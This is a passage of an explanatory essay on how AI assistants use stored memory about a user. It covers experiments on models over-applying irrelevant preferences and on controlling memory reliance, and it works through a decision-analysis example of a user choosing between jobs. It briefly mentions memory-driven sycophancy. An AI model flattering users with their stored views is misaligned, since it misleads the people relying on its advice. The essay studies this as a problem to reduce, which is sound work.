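Models seem to be fairly good at recognising when a stored preference is irrelevant to a request, but only when they don't also have to write the answer. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) gave models a task and several stored preferences, some of them irrelevant. On one benchmark, Gemma-4-31B rejected 99% of the irrelevant preferences when it only had to label each one, but used nearly all of them when it had to write the answer.

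The researchers then had the models decide which preferences to use before answering. In one version, the model labelled the preferences and wrote the answer in response to a single prompt. In another, it labelled them in a separate call, and the researchers put its labels into the prompt for the answer. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 on how strongly it reflected the preferences that should have been left out.

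| Model | Answers directly | Decides first, same prompt | Decides first, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 9.3 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 9.0 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Labelling preferences and answering in a single prompt helped the smallest model very little, because having to write an answer made its decisions worse. It rejected 84% of irrelevant preferences when labelling was its only task, but 19% when it also had to answer. Gemma's decisions worsened less, though it also rejected some preferences that it should have used. When labelling was done in a separate call, Gemma used relevant preferences about as well as when it answered directly.

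To find the cause, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly each model leaned towards applying a preference:

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

Telling the model that it would have to write an answer next raised this score before it had written anything, but telling it to write a fixed phrase next did not. In the smallest model, the average rise was about 3, which multiplies the odds of applying a preference by about 20, enough to raise a 17% chance to about 80%. The models could still tell relevant preferences from irrelevant ones almost as well as before, but they were much more likely to apply both. Subtracting a constant from the score corrected much of this problem. On held-out cases, it raised the share of irrelevant preferences that the smallest model rejected from 15% to 71%.

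Models trained to reason showed the same pattern, and giving one of them a larger reasoning budget made almost no difference. A separate decision was also less effective when users had only implied their preferences in earlier conversation, as Mara mostly does. Scores then fell from 6.2–7.3 to 4.9–6.2, and the two Ministral models did slightly better with a single prompt. The experiments covered only open models with up to 31 billion parameters, so the largest commercial assistants may behave differently.

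Still, a separate check is easy to try. Before the assistant answers Mara's question about the promotion, a separate model call, used only for this check, could assess whether a remark about late nights in one busy month is relevant to it.

### Letting the user turn memory down

Mara may be a better judge than the model of how much her past should count. She might want the assistant to draw on her whole history when it updates her CV, but to discuss the promotion without preconceptions. *Controllable Memory Usage* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scored answers from 1 (almost no reliance on memory) to 5 (following it closely). Asking for less reliance had little effect. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two small Qwen models mostly produced answers at levels 4 and 5 even when the prompt called for level 1.

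The researchers trained the two Qwen models to match the requested reliance on memory more closely. They generated several answers to each request, scored how much each answer relied on memory, and rewrote the request to ask for the level that answer had actually reached. After training the models on these pairs, they trained them further with a reward for matching the requested level and for writing a good answer. The average gap between the requested and actual levels fell from 1.57 to 1.13 in the larger model. Describing the desired level in detail in the prompt had reduced it only to 1.40.

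That is a real improvement, but the average error is still more than one level on a five-level scale, so the control is imprecise. In a small test, human judges judged that the answer meant to rely more on memory did so in 77% of pairs, compared with 65% for the detailed prompt and 50% by chance. The projects in the training and test data were synthetic. For the larger model, removing some of the notes before it answered worked nearly as well as training, and the trained version won direct comparisons by only 52% to 48%.

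Removing the notes also lets Mara be certain that they did not affect the model's answer, because the model never received them. She could ask about the promotion once with her notes and once without, and compare the advice. If the advice not to apply appears only in the first answer, she knows which notes to look at. But turning memory down doesn't correct a false note, which will still be there the next time she turns memory up.

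### Building a preference in the open

Corrections work when Mara knows what she wants and the assistant has got it wrong. If she is still making up her mind, she has no settled answer with which to correct the assistant. The assistant then has to help her form one, and should do so in a way she can follow.

*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992, published in 1993) proposed a method for surveys that put a cash value on things such as clean lakes. Its evidence includes an experiment on how serious people considered a death from each of 34 causes. One group compared each death with a loss to society of $1,000,000, and another with a loss of $10,000. Both groups rated the deaths at almost the same multiples of the loss they were given, for example 0.91 and 0.89 for a death caused by alcohol, so the implied cash values differed by a factor of about 100. People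 could compare the causes with one another but had no dollar figure in mind.

In their method, the analyst first asks the people affected what matters to them and breaks it down until each part is easy to judge. People then score each part over a stated range and say how much a move across one range is worth compared with a move across another. The analyst checks these answers against each other. For example, if someone says that one change is twice as good as a second, and the second is four times as good as a third, the first should be eight times as good as the third. Next, the analyst adds up the scores and converts them to dollars. Finally, the analyst varies the weights to see whether the result changes.

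Gregory and colleagues keep facts separate from values. Experts say how many fish a spill would kill, and residents say how much that matters. Their method also leaves a record that others can examine, but it had never been used for this purpose when they proposed it. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports a later trial of a related procedure with two managers of oyster habitats. The managers' weights seemed free of the prominence effect, though a trial with two people can't establish much.

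Asking the same question in two opposed frames comes from separate advice, not from the four steps. *Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006) cites this advice, which is to collect answers on several different scales. Carlson and Bond consider procedures as full as Gregory's too arduous for most decisions, and suggest showing people the range of each feature before they see any options. In their first experiment, 68 students chose between a cheap backpack and a comfortable one. Among students who had not seen the ranges, 47% chose the cheap one when the page had dollar bills in its corners, compared with 11% when it had clouds. Among students who had seen the ranges, the dollar bills no longer made the cheap one more popular, and only 7% of those shown the bills chose it. But the text that gave the ranges also mentioned that thick padding stops the contents from jabbing the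 wearer, so it may have reduced the pictures' influence partly by making comfort more important to everyone who read it.

### Mara settles the conflict

The assistant could start by separating Mara's factual beliefs from her values. The employer or its staff can say whether job A really takes 60 hours a week. Suppose they confirm it takes 50. The assistant then asks what she would use the money and the time for. She mentions a deposit on a flat, her daughter's bedtime and some rest.

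The assistant already has her answers to questions framed in two opposite ways, which imply that she values a free hour at $18 and at $33. It shows her both figures, explains that B's offer prices the hour at $27, and asks what she makes of the difference. It doesn't suggest that either answer is wrong.

Suppose Mara says she was picturing different hours. Five of the twelve extra hours a week are at bedtime, and she would give up about $45 for each of those but only $15 for each of the others. B's free time is then worth (5 × 45 + 7 × 15) × 46, or $15,180 a year to her, almost exactly the $15,000 it costs. But if A let her do five of its hours after her daughter was asleep, she would lose only ordinary hours, worth 12 × 15 × 46 = $8,280, and A would be clearly better. That conclusion holds as long as an ordinary hour is worth less than $27 to her, so she doesn't need to be sure of the $15.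 The most useful next step is to ask A whether she could work those five hours later in the evening.

A single weight would have hidden this. Gregory and colleagues advise analysts to watch for cases where the value of one thing depends on the level of another, since this may mean they have missed something that matters (here, the time of day).

The assistant has also influenced the result. Slovic describes a similar worry that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised about doctors. If patients form their preferences as the doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to construct those preferences, and has to do so consciously but without dominating the patient. MacLean offers no simple rule for this. It is a good sign that Mara came up with the distinction between hours herself, and it would have been a bad sign if she had merely agreed to one that the assistant proposed.

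### What to record, and for how long

The note "values free time over career" would throw most of this away. A better record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | $18–33 for an average free hour; about $45 at bedtime and $15 otherwise |
| Context | Choosing between full-time jobs of 38 to 50 hours, with a young daughter at home |
| Source | Mara's answers to two questions, and her own explanation of why they differed |
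| Possible influence | The assistant had told her that B would free 69 eight-hour days a year |
| Does not cover | Queues, taxis, or whether she wants a promotion |
| Ask again | If her job or household changes, or before another major decision |

The source matters because the remedies that reduced memory-driven sycophancy kept track of who had said what. The agent that Liang and colleagues built does not keep such a history, since a new note can overwrite an old one. Its notes also stay until a correction replaces them, so a change that Mara never mentions would not update them.

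Expiry can depend on what is at stake. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure which of two options Mara would prefer. Each month there is a 3% chance that something in her life overturns this, after which its guess is no better than a coin toss. After t months, the chance that it is right is:

p = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.97ᵗ

Under the earlier rule, the assistant should ask again after about nine months if a mistake would do 20 units of harm, and after about fifteen months if it would do 10. If a mistake would do 2 units of harm, the assistant can rely on the old note indefinitely. These figures assume the same burden of 1 unit for asking and 85% reliable answers. The monthly rate is invented, and real changes come in bursts, so the assistant should ask straight away if it learns that Mara's father has moved in.

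### What the procedure costs

The full conversation about Mara's two jobs might take half an hour, which is reasonable for a decision worth $15,000 a year but far too long for choosing a restaurant. Liang and colleagues allowed only one question per task to limit the burden on users, and say that future work should measure the benefits and drawbacks of asking more. For most requests, the assistant should answer without asking questions, state its assumption, and make the answer easy to correct.

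Showing Mara her profile takes less effort, but people approve profiles too readily. In the experiment with a secretly altered political questionnaire, participants corrected only about half of the false answers. If users approve 95% of accurate notes and 50% of false ones, Mara's approval of a note with a 70% chance of being accurate raises that chance only to 82%, while her rejection lowers it to 19%. The assistant should therefore take a rejection seriously but treat an approval as mild support.

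A more careful record also reveals more. Mara's includes details about her daughter, her evenings and how much money a free hour is worth to her. If job B's employer learned that she might value a free hour at $33, it could work out that she might accept about $72,000 instead of $75,000. An assistant that negotiates for her or drafts her emails could reveal this by accident, since the models that Jang and colleagues tested often included preferences in answers where they did not belong. The assistant could delete the detailed figures once she has decided and keep only the context and a rough range. It would have less information next time, but the added privacy may be worth that.

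Companies also have reasons to prefer silent inference. A question interrupts the user and shows that the assistant doesn't know something, and users notice these drawbacks immediately. The benefit may be that Mara avoids a bad job, which no satisfaction score will record. An inferred profile also grows without any effort from the user, and could be valuable to anyone who wants to sell her something. Asking could still work commercially. People in the PRISM follow-up found written instructions more acceptable than learning from their chat history, and Liang and colleagues did their work at Meta. But a company that judges its assistant by short trials will tend to see the drawbacks of questions and miss their benefit. Requiring the assistant to name the notes behind any major recommendation would give the company slightly more reason to check its guesses first, because users would see the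 wrong ones.
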